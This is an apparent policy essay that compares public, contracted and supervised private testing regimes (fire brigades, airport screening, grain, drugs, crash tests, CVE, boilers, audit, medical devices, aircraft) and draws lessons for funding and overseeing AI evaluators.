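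Carlson doubts that the takeover improved fire protection, because the Board was short of money and treated its firemen worse than the insurers had. Her evidence about working conditions is strong. But the insurers had openly declined to protect much of London, and the Board built stations there. A fair comparison has to include the people who now had an engine nearby as well as the firemen who were worse off.

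The comparison is weak evidence on whether public employees fight fires better than private ones, because Shaw, who had commanded the insurers' brigade, stayed on, as did the men who transferred with him. The budget changed much more than the staff. In 1875 the brigade had £71,607 for its working expenses, nearly three times what the insurers had spent. The property tax provided £43,514, insurers £18,093 and the Treasury £10,000. Parliament could in principle have paid the insurers' brigade to open more stations, but the companies wanted to leave, so it would have needed to find another contractor.

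It also mattered which public body took over the service. The committee of 1862 wanted to put the brigade under the police, as Liverpool and Manchester did. The government gave it to the Board partly because firemen needed more training than ordinary constables, and of a different kind. Ewen finds that people increasingly associated police fire brigades elsewhere with heavier damage than they did independent, well-equipped ones. Birmingham separated the two services in 1879 after its police brigade mishandled a house fire in which four people died. Such cases are weaker evidence than a proper comparison of towns, but they suggest that a government taking over skilled work should not simply add it to the duties of an existing force.

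Firefighting is easier to judge than AI evaluation, because anyone can see whether a building has burned down. London's experience is more useful for understanding how much a private service will protect. The insurers were competent and had money at stake, but they protected London only as far as their own losses justified. An insurer that tests AI products has a similar reason to concentrate on the harms its policies cover.

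### US airport screening

Before 2001, American airlines had to screen their passengers under Federal Aviation Administration rules, and they usually hired security companies to do it. An airline had little to gain from paying for better screening than its rivals had, because passengers chose flights mainly by price and schedule, and much of the harm from a hijacking could fall on people who were not its customers.

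The General Accounting Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, had warned for years about problems with airport screening. Screeners earned so little that fast-food jobs at the same airports could pay better. Many soon left, and their inexperienced replacements missed dangerous objects in government tests.

In November 2001, after the attacks of 11 September, Congress passed the Aviation and Transportation Security Act. The act created the Transportation Security Administration (TSA) and gave it a year to put federal screeners in the airports. Passengers paid part of the cost through a new fee on their tickets, and taxpayers covered much of the rest.

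The rules at the time of the attacks allowed passengers to carry short-bladed knives, so a federal employee following them would have let the knives through too. The attacks were therefore not simply a failure by private screeners. The takeover changed the rules, pay, training and employer at about the same time, so a before-and-after comparison cannot isolate the effect of public employment.

The Act allowed a better comparison of public and private screening by letting five airports, including San Francisco, keep private screeners under federal contract as a trial. Other airports could later apply to do the same. The contractors follow TSA procedures, and the law requires them to match federal pay and benefits. They differ from the pre-2001 contractors in the two ways that had caused the most trouble, because the government now buys the service and companies cannot win contracts by cutting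 wages below the federal level.

Federal screeners have continued to miss weapons and mock explosives in covert tests. In 2015, journalists reported leaked results showing that screeners had missed nearly all of them. Such tests show that public employment does not guarantee good screening, but they cannot show whether contractors would do better unless testers try the same objects on both groups. The government keeps most detailed results secret because they would help an attacker.

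Costs are also hard to compare. The TSA once estimated that contractors were considerably more expensive, but the Government Accountability Office found that the estimate left out some of the government's costs, including part of its employees' retirement benefits. When the TSA revised its figures, the gap shrank. Airports that choose contractors may differ from other airports in size and traffic, which affects how many screeners they need.

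Covert testing works for airport screening because the tester knows where the weapon is. Someone could test an AI evaluator in a similar way, by giving it a model with a known dangerous capability and checking whether it finds that capability. This would catch careless work, but it would be a weaker test of whether the evaluator could recognise a danger that nobody had yet thought to plant.

### US grain inspection

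Grain buyers often pay for cargo they have not seen, relying on a certificate that states its grade. The US Grain Standards Act of 1916 provided for national grades and had the Department of Agriculture license the inspectors who applied them. The inspectors worked for states, local trade associations or private firms, and the grain trade paid fees for their work.

In the 1970s federal investigators uncovered corruption at export ports, especially around New Orleans. Inspectors had taken bribes to certify dirty ships as fit to carry grain or to give cargoes better grades than they deserved, and foreign buyers complained about the grain they received. All of these inspectors needed a federal licence, which showed that they were qualified to grade grain but did little to protect them from grain companies' pressure to reach a particular result.

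In 1976, Congress created the Federal Grain Inspection Service, whose employees would inspect grain at export ports unless the service delegated the work to a state agency. Private agencies lost this work, but they could still inspect grain within the United States if the service designated them. Designated agencies work under federal supervision and may not have financial ties to the grain business. Users continued to pay fees for inspection, so taxpayers did not have to cover the full cost of inspections at the ports.

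The split makes sense because a false certificate does the most damage at the ports. The known corruption was concentrated there, and a single certificate could cover an entire shipload. A foreign buyer might discover the problem only after the cargo had crossed an ocean, and one port's bad grain could make buyers distrust all American exports. A domestic buyer can more easily have a delivery inspected again and complain to the seller. Grain is also inspected at far more places inland than at the ports, so a complete federal takeover would have needed a much larger staff.

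It is harder to say how much the public employees themselves improved inspection, because the 1976 law also brought closer supervision and stricter rules on conflicts of interest. Those changes might have reduced bribery even with private inspectors.

Grain inspectors use judgement, for instance in deciding whether kernels are damaged or a sample smells musty. But they apply common standards, and a second inspector can examine a sample of the same grain. AI evaluators have no such standards yet, and making them government employees would not create any.

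## Public testing paid for by contracts and industry fees

A government can take responsibility for testing without employing every tester or having taxpayers cover the full cost. When federal inspectors took over grain grading at American export ports, they charged the grain trade for their work, and San Francisco's airport kept private screeners under a federal contract. American drug review relies heavily on industry fees, while the government's car crash tests and the main public catalogue of software flaws rely on contractors.

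### The doctors' council that judged medicines

In 1905 the American Medical Association (AMA) set up a Council on Pharmacy and Chemistry to judge medicines. At the time, manufacturers could sell almost any medicine without revealing its ingredients. A company that wanted the Council's approval had to disclose its product's ingredients and support its claims, and the AMA's laboratory analysed some products. The Council published a book of the medicines it accepted, and from about 1930 their makers could display its seal.

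The Council's members were mostly academic scientists who worked unpaid, so manufacturers could not pressure them by threatening to withhold fees. The AMA's journal refused advertisements for medicines that the Council had not accepted, which gave the Council some power over manufacturers but cost the AMA advertising income. The AMA dropped the seal in 1955, and its advertising income rose sharply over the next few years. Money may not have been the only reason for dropping the seal, since a federal agency was by then reviewing the safety of new drugs.

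Manufacturers could also ignore the Council. In 1937 the S. E. Massengill Company of Tennessee made a liquid form of sulfanilamide, an early antibacterial drug, by dissolving it in diethylene glycol, which is poisonous. The company checked the taste and appearance of its "Elixir Sulfanilamide" but not its toxicity, and never submitted it to the Council. The elixir killed more than 100 people, many of them children.

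The AMA's laboratory quickly identified the poison, so the private testers were competent, but they had no power to make a careless company use them. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had little more power. It could seize the elixir only because the word "elixir" implied that the product contained alcohol, which it did not. If Massengill had called it a "solution", the FDA would have had no legal grounds to act.

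In 1938 Congress required manufacturers to give the FDA evidence that a new drug was safe before selling it. Voluntary AI testing has the same weakness as the AMA's scheme, because the developer that takes the least care may be the least likely to invite an evaluator.

### Companies run the trials and the FDA judges them

The 1938 law left drug testing to manufacturers, who still design and pay for the trials of their own drugs, usually with help from hospitals and specialist research firms. The FDA can comment on a trial's design beforehand. It then reviews the data, inspects some of the trial sites, and decides whether to approve the drug for sale. Industry fees pay for this review but not for the trials, which cost far more.

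In 1962, after the sedative thalidomide had caused severe birth defects, mostly outside the United States, Congress also required manufacturers to prove that their drugs worked. The FDA now had to review thousands of products that it had let onto the market since 1938 on evidence of safety alone. It didn't have enough staff, so in 1966 it contracted with the National Academy of Sciences, a private non-profit body, to do the review.

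The Academy assembled panels of outside experts, who judged each product from published research, evidence supplied by the manufacturer and their own experience, without running new trials. The contract gave the FDA expertise it lacked, and the panels finished in about three years. The FDA then had the slower work of turning their opinions into legal decisions and removing drugs from sale, and some manufacturers fought it in court. By 1984 the FDA had found 2,225 of 3,443 products effective and 1,051 ineffective, with the rest still undecided.

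An AI regulator could copy this division of labour by letting developers run most of the tests and judging the results itself. It could also repeat many tests much faster than the FDA could repeat a drug trial, which can take years and requires new patients. But it would need staff who could tell whether the developer had tested for the right dangers.

### What drug makers' fees pay for

By the early 1990s, manufacturers and patients were complaining about how long the FDA took to approve drugs. The Prescription Drug User Fee Act of 1992 let the agency charge manufacturers fees, use the money to hire more reviewers, and work toward target times for its reviews.

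Fees now pay for about half of the whole agency, which also regulates food, medical devices and tobacco. They make up $3.641 billion of its $7.069 billion budget for the 2026 financial year, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) Budget* (2026). The share is larger for human drugs, at $1.813 billion of $2.498 billion (73%). For the review work that the 1992 law covers, it is 77%, or $1.36 billion of $1.76 billion, according to FDA's *Financial Report to Congress Prescription Drug User Fee Amendments FY 2025*.

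The FDA's drug review program gets 77% of its money from the companies it judges. This gives those companies less influence than it might seem to, because a drug maker can't take its application to a more lenient American agency, and it owes the application fee when it applies, whatever the FDA later decides. Only 20% of the planned fee income comes from applications, and the other 80% comes from annual charges on drugs already approved for sale.

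The FDA works out a target for total income under a formula in the law, then sets these annual charges to reach it. Each approval can add another product to the list of those charged, but a longer list mainly lowers the fee for each product, so the charges do little to reward the FDA for approving more drugs. The FDA also pools the money and describes the charges as "not a fee for service".

The law exempts some companies from paying, including small businesses submitting their first application and the makers of many drugs for rare diseases. In 2025 these and other exceptions covered about 43% of applications, weighted by the fee each would normally owe. Getting a review therefore need not depend on a company's ability to pay.

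Manufacturers have more influence as a group than individually. Congress must renew the fees every five years, and before each renewal the FDA negotiates fees and review-time goals with manufacturers. The current authority expires on 30 September 2027. If it lapsed, the agency could no longer collect the money that pays for most of its drug reviewers. Citeline's *US FDA Could Miss User Fee Spending Triggers With House FY 2026*, from the drug industry's trade press, points to continuing concern that fees give companies too much influence over the agency.

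Congress also worried that it might replace tax money with fees. The FDA can collect and spend the fees only if Congress keeps the agency's general funding above an inflation-adjusted 1997 level and the agency spends a minimum amount of tax money on drug review. In 2025 that minimum was about $288 million, and the FDA spent $399 million. These conditions protect the public contribution, but if Congress cut tax funding deeply enough, the agency could lose its fees too. Citeline reported that FDA staff feared something like this under a House budget proposal for 2026, unless the agency cut other work to protect drug review.

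As a cushion, the FDA carries unspent fees forward. It had about 11.5 weeks' worth at the end of the 2025 financial year.

### Whether the fees made review faster or less safe

BIO (2026), the biotechnology industry's lobby group, credits the fees with largely ending the "drug lag", in which Americans waited longer than people elsewhere for new medicines. BIO isn't a neutral source, because its members pay the fees and benefit from fast approvals, but reviews did get faster. The General Accounting Office found in 2002 that the median approval time for standard new drugs had fallen from about 27 months in 1993 to 14 months in 2001.

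The money may not have had to come from industry. The political scientist Daniel Carpenter and colleagues found in 2003 that approval times depended on the number of FDA staff, and that the source of their pay made little difference. If so, Congress could have achieved much of the same speedup with taxes, but manufacturers' fees were the funding it was willing to provide.

The evidence on safety is mixed. The General Accounting Office found that companies withdrew for safety reasons about 3.5% of the new drugs approved in the eight years after the law, compared with 3.1% of those approved in the eight years before. Withdrawals are rare enough that a few drugs could account for the difference. In 2008 Carpenter and two other co-authors reported that the FDA approved many drugs shortly before its deadlines, and that these drugs were more likely to have serious safety problems later. FDA staff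 disputed the data. If the finding is right, the danger comes from the deadlines that manufacturers negotiated along with the fees, and a taxpayer-funded agency with the same deadlines would face it too.

Pooled fees for AI evaluation could follow most of this design, but far fewer companies would pay them. In 2025 the FDA collected annual fees on 2,781 drug products, while fees on frontier developers might come from half a dozen companies. Each would have much more to gain from lobbying against the fees than a drug company does.

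### Government crash tests in private laboratories

Car buyers in the United States can consult two sets of crash ratings. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), a federal agency, has published one since the late 1970s. Insurers fund the other through the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which began crash-testing new cars for its ratings in 1995.

The government programme pays private laboratories to run its crash tests. According to GAO's *Vehicle Safety* (2005), NHTSA chose which models to test, bought them from ordinary dealers and sent them to five contractors. In the 2004 financial year it carried out 85 crash tests and 36 rollover tests on a budget of $7.7 million. Taxpayers covered the cost, and carmakers had no say over which laboratory tested their cars.

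Crash tests are well suited to contracting because NHTSA can specify almost everything that matters. In the frontal test, the contractor tows the car into a rigid barrier at 35 miles an hour with belted dummies in the front seats, and instruments record the forces on the dummies' heads and chests. NHTSA can check the readings and order a repeat. A contract for testing whether an AI model can help design a weapon would be much harder to write, because a contractor could follow every written instruction and still not try very hard to draw out the model's abilities.

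Buying from a dealer also stops a carmaker from submitting a specially strengthened car. IIHS buys from dealers too, according to its *About our tests*. If a carmaker asks for a test outside the normal schedule, the carmaker reimburses the institute for the vehicle. An AI evaluator can sign up for a released model like any other customer and compare it with the version the developer supplied, but it can't do this for an unreleased model.

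The insurers' institute, IIHS, has repeatedly tested for dangers that the government's programme missed. NHTSA's frontal test spreads the impact across the whole front of the car, which mainly tests the seat belts and airbags. In 1995 IIHS introduced an offset test, in which only about 40% of the car's width hits the barrier. This concentrates the impact on one side and shows whether the passenger compartment holds its shape. Edmunds' *Sorting out the vehicle safety testing programs* reports that most cars that IIHS rated marginal or poor in its first published results had at least three of the government's five stars, and some had four or five.

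Both sets of results could be right. A car might have excellent seat belts and a weak frame, and a buyer who saw only the government's stars would not have learned about the frame. GAO's comparison shows how far the two programmes still differed ten years later:

| Feature | Government programme | Insurers' institute |
|---|---|---|
| Full-width frontal crash | Yes | No |
| Offset frontal crash | No | Yes |
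| Barrier in the side crash | Shaped like the front of a car | Shaped like the front of a pickup or SUV |
| Dummy in the side crash | Average-sized man | Small woman |
| Inspection of the wreck to adjust the rating | No | Yes |
| Rollover test | Yes | No |

IIHS designed its side test around evidence that the high fronts of pickups and SUVs often hit people in the head. NHTSA's side rating at the time did not count head injuries.

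The government was sometimes ahead too. It alone tested for rollovers, which made up only about 2% of reported crashes but caused almost a third of deaths among people in passenger vehicles. In 2010 it added another test that IIHS didn't run, in which a car slides sideways into a pole, according to Cars.com's *NHTSA revamps five star safety ratings* (2010).

### Why the insurers could move faster

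Adrian Lund, who led IIHS, told Edmunds that his institute was generally ahead of the government "because we can move more quickly". He had an interest in saying so, but GAO describes a real difference in procedure. NHTSA usually invited comments before it changed a test, and its policy was to revise the legal minimum standards for cars before considering changes to the ratings. IIHS could change its tests whenever it chose. It developed its side test without consulting carmakers, although it told them about the test before introducing it.

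Slower procedures have some benefits. Carmakers complained to GAO that the European and Australian programmes sometimes gave them only six months' notice of expensive changes. They also disliked the programmes' use of inspectors' judgements about wrecked cars, which NHTSA avoided because two inspectors might disagree and others could not reliably repeat the results. A rating based only on instruments is easier to defend, but it can miss damage that nobody thought to measure.

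By 2005 most cars were getting four or five stars from the government, so the ratings no longer gave buyers much help or carmakers much reason to improve. NHTSA made the tests harder in 2010, but critics later made the same complaint. A director of the National Consumers League calls the five-star rating "a mere participation trophy" in the group's *NHTSA Delays Updates to the Five-Star Safety Rating Program*.

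Congress had told NHTSA to update the ratings, and in late 2024 the agency finalized plans to add pedestrian protection and four driver-assistance technologies. The carmakers' trade association then asked for a delay of at least a year, partly because NHTSA had not published the procedures for its pedestrian tests. NHTSA (2025) postponed the changes to the 2027 model year. In August 2026, according to PolicyRisk's *NHTSA Axes Old Tests*, the agency proposed further delays and an end to its dynamic rollover test, though it would still rate how top-heavy a car is.

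NHTSA has also lost many of the people who could design tests and supervise contractors. NHTSA's *Budget Estimates Fiscal Year 2027* lists the equivalent of 782 full-time staff in 2025 and 590 in 2026, and requests 544 for 2027. These figures cover the whole agency, so they don't show how many worked on crash ratings. An agency that hires private laboratories still needs its own experts to decide what to buy and to recognise bad work.

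GAO also describes mixed arrangements abroad. Five governments and several motor clubs and consumer organisations sponsored Europe's programme, and each sponsor agreed to perform or pay for some of the tests. Governments had votes but no veto. Officials there said this let them change tests without going through government procedures.

### The software catalogue with one payer

Security staff around the world refer to software flaws by their CVE identifiers. CVE stands for Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures, a public catalogue that MITRE, an American non-profit, has run since 1999. If one company's scanner and another company's repair notice cite the same CVE number, readers can tell that they concern the same flaw. The catalogue is close to a pure public good, and it becomes more useful as more people adopt its numbers.

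The US government pays for the CVE program through a contract between MITRE and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). On 15 April 2025, MITRE confirmed that the funding would run out the next day. It warned that a break in service would harm national vulnerability databases, the response to cyberattacks and critical infrastructure, according to the Dutch Tweakers report *Beheer van CVE-bugs komt in gevaar door verlopen contract met Mitre Corporation*.

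CISA extended the contract late that night, as Nextgov's *CISA extends MITRE-backed CVE contract hours before its lapse* (2025) reported. According to The Record's *CISA extends CVE program contract with MITRE*, the $57.8 million contract already included an option to continue until 16 March 2026, so CISA only had to exercise it. Companies and governments worldwide relied on the service, yet it came within hours of losing its funding because one agency had not yet exercised that option.

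Nothing suggests that MITRE had done the work badly. But the CVE programme had only one customer, Washington, so it was more vulnerable to that customer's hesitation than a contractor with many customers would have been. Its other users had little reason to contribute while Washington paid, and no other organisation was ready to take over the catalogue. CyberInsider reported that, hours before CISA confirmed the extension, several of the programme's board members announced a non-profit CVE Foundation, which they hoped would move oversight of the catalogue to a more neutral and international body.

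The immediate danger has since passed. The board heard in January 2026 that there would be "no funding cliff in March", and CSO Online's *CVE program funding secured, easing fears of repeat crisis* (2026) reported that CISA and MITRE had renegotiated the contract. Unnamed sources told CSO Online that the programme appeared to have moved to a protected line in CISA's budget, and CISA's acting director called the programme "fully funded". But even the programme's board could not see the terms of the new contract, according to ChannelNews' *Le financement du programme CVE finalement pérennisé par la Cisa*. The United States is still the only funder, and outsiders cannot verify that the money is secure.

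Members of Congress have considered giving the arrangement a firmer legal basis by writing CISA's role into law through the annual defence bill, according to a June report (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Planned NDAA amendment would codify CISA’s role in cyber vulnerability program*). By August, officials were warning that rigid rules could stop the programme from adapting (DiMolfetta, 2026, *A key cybersecurity system is getting a closer look from Congress*). Both concerns are reasonable, and a law could address them by requiring CISA to keep the service going and give notice before ending a contract, without fixing how MITRE must describe each flaw.

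The catalogue needs to adapt because AI is helping people find flaws much faster. By mid-September 2026 it had added more than 67,000 entries that year and was forecast to add 96,000 by the end of it, according to IT Pro's *CISA’s CVE program shake-up*. That month CISA published a plan to improve the quality of the records and the programme's governance, but set no deadlines. *CISA outlines improvement plan for CVE program* (Starks, 2026) reports that experts were sceptical, partly because CISA had not released the baseline figures outsiders would need to measure progress.

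A private AI evaluator that depends on one government contract would face the same risk as MITRE, and European and British authorities already buy some AI testing through such contracts. A minister who disliked a finding could let the contract expire without disputing the finding. A contract that runs for several years, requires long notice and pays for a reserve would make this harder. Several governments could also share the cost, as Europe's crash-test sponsors did, so that the evaluator could keep working if one withdrew, though they would have to agree on what to test.

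## Private inspection under public supervision

Governments more often supervise private inspectors than buy tests under contract. The tested companies pay the inspectors, so taxpayers need to cover at most the cost of supervision. But American grain inspectors took bribes despite holding federal licences, so a supervisor has to check inspectors' work as well as license them.

### Steam boilers and electrical goods

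When the Hartford Steam Boiler Inspection and Insurance Company opened in 1866, boilers in the United States were exploding at a rate of about one every four days. The company sold inspection and insurance together. Like London's fire insurers, it saved money by preventing damage, and it could refuse to insure an owner who would not repair a weak boiler. It also wrote specifications for boiler design, manufacture and maintenance. Brennan records in *One Code, One Inspector, One Stamp, One Hundred Years* that the boiler manufacturers' own association adopted them in the late 1880s.

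Owners who bought no insurance got no such inspection, and few laws stopped anyone from building a weak boiler. In 1905 a boiler explosion at a shoe factory in Brockton, Massachusetts, killed 58 people, and a boiler at another shoe factory, in Lynn, exploded the next year. A five-person Board of Boiler Rules then drafted a short set of limits, which the state legislature endorsed. Cast-iron boilers, for example, could run at no more than 25 pounds per square inch. The American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME) followed with a much fuller code in 1914. Some manufacturers objected to its limits on steam pressure, and several railroad managers wanted different inspection rules, according to ASME's *The True Harnessing of Steam*.

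ASME had no power to enforce its code, so states and cities wrote it into their laws. They also needed people to check boilers against it. Insurers already had inspectors, and many states let them carry out the legally required inspections. An insurer's inspector must pass an examination to receive a state commission, a personal authority to inspect. The insurer pays the inspector, who also reports to the state. The state issues the certificate the owner needs to run the boiler, and its own employees inspect uninsured boilers. In 1919 chief inspectors founded the National Board of Boiler and Pressure Vessel Inspectors, whose common examination lets an inspector qualify once and work in many states.

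The inspector holds the commission personally, so an employer that presses him to pass a bad boiler is asking him to risk his career. The insurer that employs him has little reason to do this, since it pays if the boiler explodes. The arrangement has lasted more than a century, and Hartford Steam Boiler's *Instructional Seminars and Training Services* still advertises inspections that codes and regulators require.

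Boilers are an easy case, though, because nobody can hide an explosion and the technology changes slowly enough for a committee to keep the code up to date. AI evaluators usually don't insure the models they test, and those models may change several times a year.

Fire insurers also backed Underwriters Laboratories (UL), which the engineer William Merrill founded in Chicago in 1894 to test electrical equipment. Manufacturers pay for the tests, and UL's inspectors later visit factories to check that products still match the tested sample. Local electrical codes came to require approved equipment, which gave UL's private approval legal weight. In 1988 the Occupational Safety and Health Administration, which regulates American workplaces, set up a scheme to recognise UL and its competitors. The agency audits the laboratories and can withdraw their recognition, but leaves product testing to them.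 Manufacturers can shop around for a laboratory, as drivers can for a garage, but detailed written standards limit how much a lenient laboratory can help them.

### Company audit before and after Enron

Financial auditors check companies' accounts on behalf of investors, but the companies pay them. Until 2002 the American audit profession largely supervised itself, with the big firms reviewing one another's procedures. In December 2001 the energy company Enron went bankrupt after hiding debts and inflating its profits. Its auditor, Arthur Andersen, had earned $25 million from the audit in 2000 and $27 million from other work for Enron. Andersen had later destroyed Enron documents. Within weeks of the bankruptcy, the rival firm Deloitte published a review that gave Andersen's procedures a clean report.

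The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 let private firms continue to do audits but took supervision away from the profession. It created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), a non-profit body overseen by the SEC, the financial markets regulator. The PCAOB registers audit firms, sets their standards, inspects their work and punishes misconduct. Companies still pay their auditors, but a committee of independent directors must now choose them, which managers often did before.

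The PCAOB inspects audit firms every year if they audit more than 100 public companies, and at least every three years otherwise. Its inspectors choose which audits to examine, mostly by risk and partly at random, and the firm cannot influence the choice. They read the auditors' working papers and question the people who did the work, but they do not audit the company again. The PCAOB's *Staff Update on 2024 Inspection Activities* (2025) reports that inspectors examined 171 firms that year and reviewed parts of more than 800 public company audits.

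The most closely watched result is the share of audits with a "Part I.A" deficiency, meaning that the auditor signed its opinion without enough evidence to support it. The accounts may still be correct. If an AI evaluator declared a model harmless after an hour of testing, its evaluation would have the same kind of deficiency, even if the model was harmless.

| Year of inspection | All inspected firms | Big Four firms |
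|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 29% | 12% |
| 2021 | 34% | 16% |
| 2022 | 40% | 26% |
| 2023 | 46% | 26% |
| 2024 | 39% | 20% |

The figures for all firms come from Thomson Reuters' *Audit deficiency rate drops in 2024 in sign of improvement* (2025), and the older Big Four figures come from its *Preliminary inspection results show improvement for large audit firms this year* (2025). The Big Four (Deloitte, EY, KPMG and PwC) audit about 80% of the American stock market by value. Inspectors pick risky audits, so the rates overstate how common bad audits are. Even so, the rates are high for a profession that the PCAOB has inspected for over twenty years.

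The PCAOB keeps criticisms of a firm's quality controls private for 12 months and publishes them only if the firm hasn't fixed the problems by then, as it did in two cases it announced in September (PCAOB, 2026). This gives the firm a strong reason to fix them, but clients don't hear about the problems during those 12 months. A similar rule could suit AI evaluations, where publishing a flaw before the developer has fixed it might help an attacker.

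A compulsory levy provides $306.0 million of the PCAOB's $362.1 million budget for 2026, according to SEC (2026). Public companies pay $280.3 million of the levy, and brokers and dealers pay the rest. The PCAOB therefore doesn't depend on the goodwill of the audit firms it inspects.

### How politicians reshaped the audit regulator

Because of the levy, the PCAOB also doesn't have to ask Congress for money every year, but Congress can still abolish the PCAOB. In May 2025 the House passed a budget bill, 215 to 214, that would have moved the PCAOB's work into the SEC (TXCPA, *Saved by the Byrd Rule*, 2025). The levy would have ended too (Ho, *Former regulators, academics say provision to eliminate PCAOB violates Byrd Rule*, 2025). In June the Senate's parliamentarian, who advises on its rules, found that the proposal did not belong in a budget bill. It would therefore have needed 60 of 100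 votes to stay in the bill, and the Senate dropped it.

The SEC, which appoints the PCAOB's members and approves its budget, then changed the organisation without needing a new law. In January 2026 it cut the budget by 9.4% and named four new members, keeping only one from the old board. The new chairman, Demetrios Logothetis, had spent forty years at EY. In June the PCAOB proposed dropping a requirement that the largest firms hire an outside expert to evaluate their quality controls, according to Law360's *PCAOB Eyes Rollbacks Of Biden-Era Quality Control Rules*. In August it was planning to close its investor advocate's office (Cohn 2026, *PCAOB reorganizes investor advocate and other offices*). It has also approved a smaller budget of $350 million for 2027, which still needs the SEC's consent.

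The SEC's chairman, Paul Atkins, reasonably argues for watching the budget closely because the levy works like a tax on companies, and a body with a guaranteed income may otherwise spend too much. The SEC still intends to punish auditors and is setting up its own group to investigate them, according to National Law Review's *Reading Between the Lines* (2026). The SEC can make its cases public before they end, whereas the PCAOB must keep its cases confidential until then, which gives firms a reason to drag them out.

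In August 2026 the PCAOB reported that its inspectors had found Part I.A deficiencies in only 8% (20 of 256) of the Big Four audits they examined in 2025. Ho and Flook (2026) report in *Big Four firms show significant improvement in PCAOB audit inspection results* that EY's rate fell from 28% to 5% in a year. EY credited a $1 billion investment in technology and staff.

George Kramer, who worked in the PCAOB's legal office for 12 years, doubts that better auditing explains all of the improvement in the Big Four's inspection results. In CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are the Big Four Auditors’ PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good* (2026), he calculates that the recent trend would have led to a rate of 14% to 17%. The PCAOB published no study of the causes, although it had published one for a smaller improvement the year before. The four reports were ready on three dates over nine weeks, whereas the previous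 year's all had the same date. Kramer suspects that firms persuaded the new board to remove some findings, which the law allows it to do after a firm objects to a draft. He has no direct evidence and calls his explanation speculative.

His trend line starts in 2022, which makes the new figure look more unusual than it is. In 2020, the Big Four's rate was 12% and Deloitte's was 4%, so these firms had come close to such results before. But outsiders can't settle the question, because the law keeps draft findings secret. They used to worry mainly about whether auditors were doing their job, but now they also have to worry about whether the supervisor is doing its job.

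### Medical devices and the breast-implant fraud

European countries rely on private inspectors called notified bodies to check medical devices. A manufacturer must involve a notified body before it can sell any device above the lowest risk class. National authorities designate the bodies, but the manufacturer chooses one and pays it. Under the rules that applied until 2021, the authorities had very little to do before a device reached the market (GMP Review, 2012).

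Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), a French company, was for many years one of the largest makers of silicone breast implants. Its notified body was TÜV Rheinland, a German inspection company. PIP filled many of its implants with industrial silicone instead of the approved medical gel. Clinica's *10,000 pages of PIP docs and more than a dozen on-site audits* reports that TÜV Rheinland maintained it had done its job and cited more than a dozen audits on PIP's premises. But PIP knew when the auditors were coming, and its staff hid the industrial silicone. French health inspectors uncovered the fraud in 2010, after surgeons reported that an unusual number of the implants were rupturing.

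TÜV Rheinland could have inspected without warning, because the European directive then in force required manufacturers to accept unannounced inspections, according to Jones Day's *French Supreme Court Clarifies Surveillance Obligations of Notified Bodies* (2019). But the European Court of Justice ruled in 2017 that notified bodies had no general duty to make such inspections, and had to act only once they had evidence that a device might break the rules (Mezher, *EU Court of Justice Clarifies Product Liability for Notified Bodies*, 2017). An inspector that wants to keep its client has little reason to make unannounced inspections if they are unpopular and optional.

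A French court that found TÜV negligent in 2013 noticed another weakness. The auditors who visited PIP worked for TÜV's French company, which was not a notified body. According to CMS's *French PIP/TÜV decision*, the court thought this company should have limited itself to help with administration, finance and translation. The authorities had designated an organisation, which told them little about the people who would walk round the factory. American states avoid this problem with boilers by commissioning each inspector personally. (TÜV appealed, and the litigation over its liability went on for years.)

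The European Union responded in 2013 with stricter rules for its roughly 80 notified bodies. Medical Xpress' *EU improves safety of implants after PIP scandal* (2013) reports that a country could no longer designate a body until experts from the European Commission and other countries had helped assess it. National authorities also had to monitor the bodies regularly. Under separate measures, the bodies were to make unannounced inspections and check product samples. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2017/745 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2017) went further by requiring documented procedures for each stage of a body's work, from application to surveillance, and a surprise visit at least once every five years.

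The European Commission considers the joint assessments useful because they led countries to interpret the criteria for designating inspectors more consistently. It is judging its own scheme, but the claim is plausible, since a country that approved a weak inspector would previously have put patients across Europe at risk.

There were then too few inspectors to apply the stricter rules. Every notified body had to apply for a new designation, and only about 20 had one when the 2017 regulation took effect in May 2021. They also had to re-examine thousands of devices already on sale, against more demanding standards of evidence. By October 2022 they had received more than 8,000 applications and issued fewer than 2,000 certificates. Hospitals and manufacturers warned that useful devices would disappear from the market, and in 2023 the EU postponed the deadlines to the end of 2027 for higher-risk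 devices and 2028 for the rest.

The pandemic caused some of the delay by interrupting factory visits. But the EU had also raised its standards for both inspectors and devices at once, which made each certificate slower to produce and reduced the number of organisations that could issue one. A government that licenses AI evaluators could easily repeat this mistake, because so few organisations can test a frontier model.

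### Aircraft makers that certify their own aircraft

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) is responsible for certifying that American airliners are safe, but it lets manufacturers' employees do much of the work. At Boeing, these employees belong to a separate unit that represents the FAA. Boeing pays them, while the FAA decides which tasks to delegate and audits how the unit does them.

A type certificate confirms that an aircraft design meets the safety rules, and an airworthiness certificate confirms that a finished aircraft matches the approved design and is safe to fly. Approving a new design takes engineering judgement, whereas issuing an airworthiness certificate is closer to a final inspection on a production line.

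In October 2018 and March 2019, two nearly new Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed, killing 346 people. In both crashes, software called MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down because of faulty readings from one sensor. Boeing had made MCAS considerably more powerful during development, and some of the FAA engineers who reviewed the aircraft did not know how much the software had changed. A 2020 report by a U.S. House committee cited an internal Boeing survey from 2016 of employees who worked on the FAA's behalf, in which 39% of respondents perceived potential undue pressure.

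Congress passed a reform law at the end of 2020. It gave the FAA the power to approve each member of a manufacturer's certification unit, prohibited managers from interfering with the unit's work, and limited how far the FAA could delegate decisions about critical new design features. These changes fairly directly address the faults that led to the crashes.

The FAA's best-known sanction was less relevant to the two 737 MAX crashes. In November 2019 the agency stopped Boeing from issuing airworthiness certificates for new MAX aircraft, and in 2022 it did the same for the 787 because of production defects. Both aircraft that crashed had the MCAS software that the approved design called for, so an FAA inspector who compared them with that design at the factory would have had no reason to reject them over it.

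Public inspectors also missed a fault they were responsible for catching. In January 2024 a panel blew out of a 737 MAX shortly after take-off because workers at Boeing's factory had not refitted its bolts. FAA staff were still signing the certificate for every new MAX at that time. The bolts belonged behind an interior panel, so a final inspection was unlikely to reveal that they were missing. Someone would have had to watch the earlier work or examine its records to catch the mistake.

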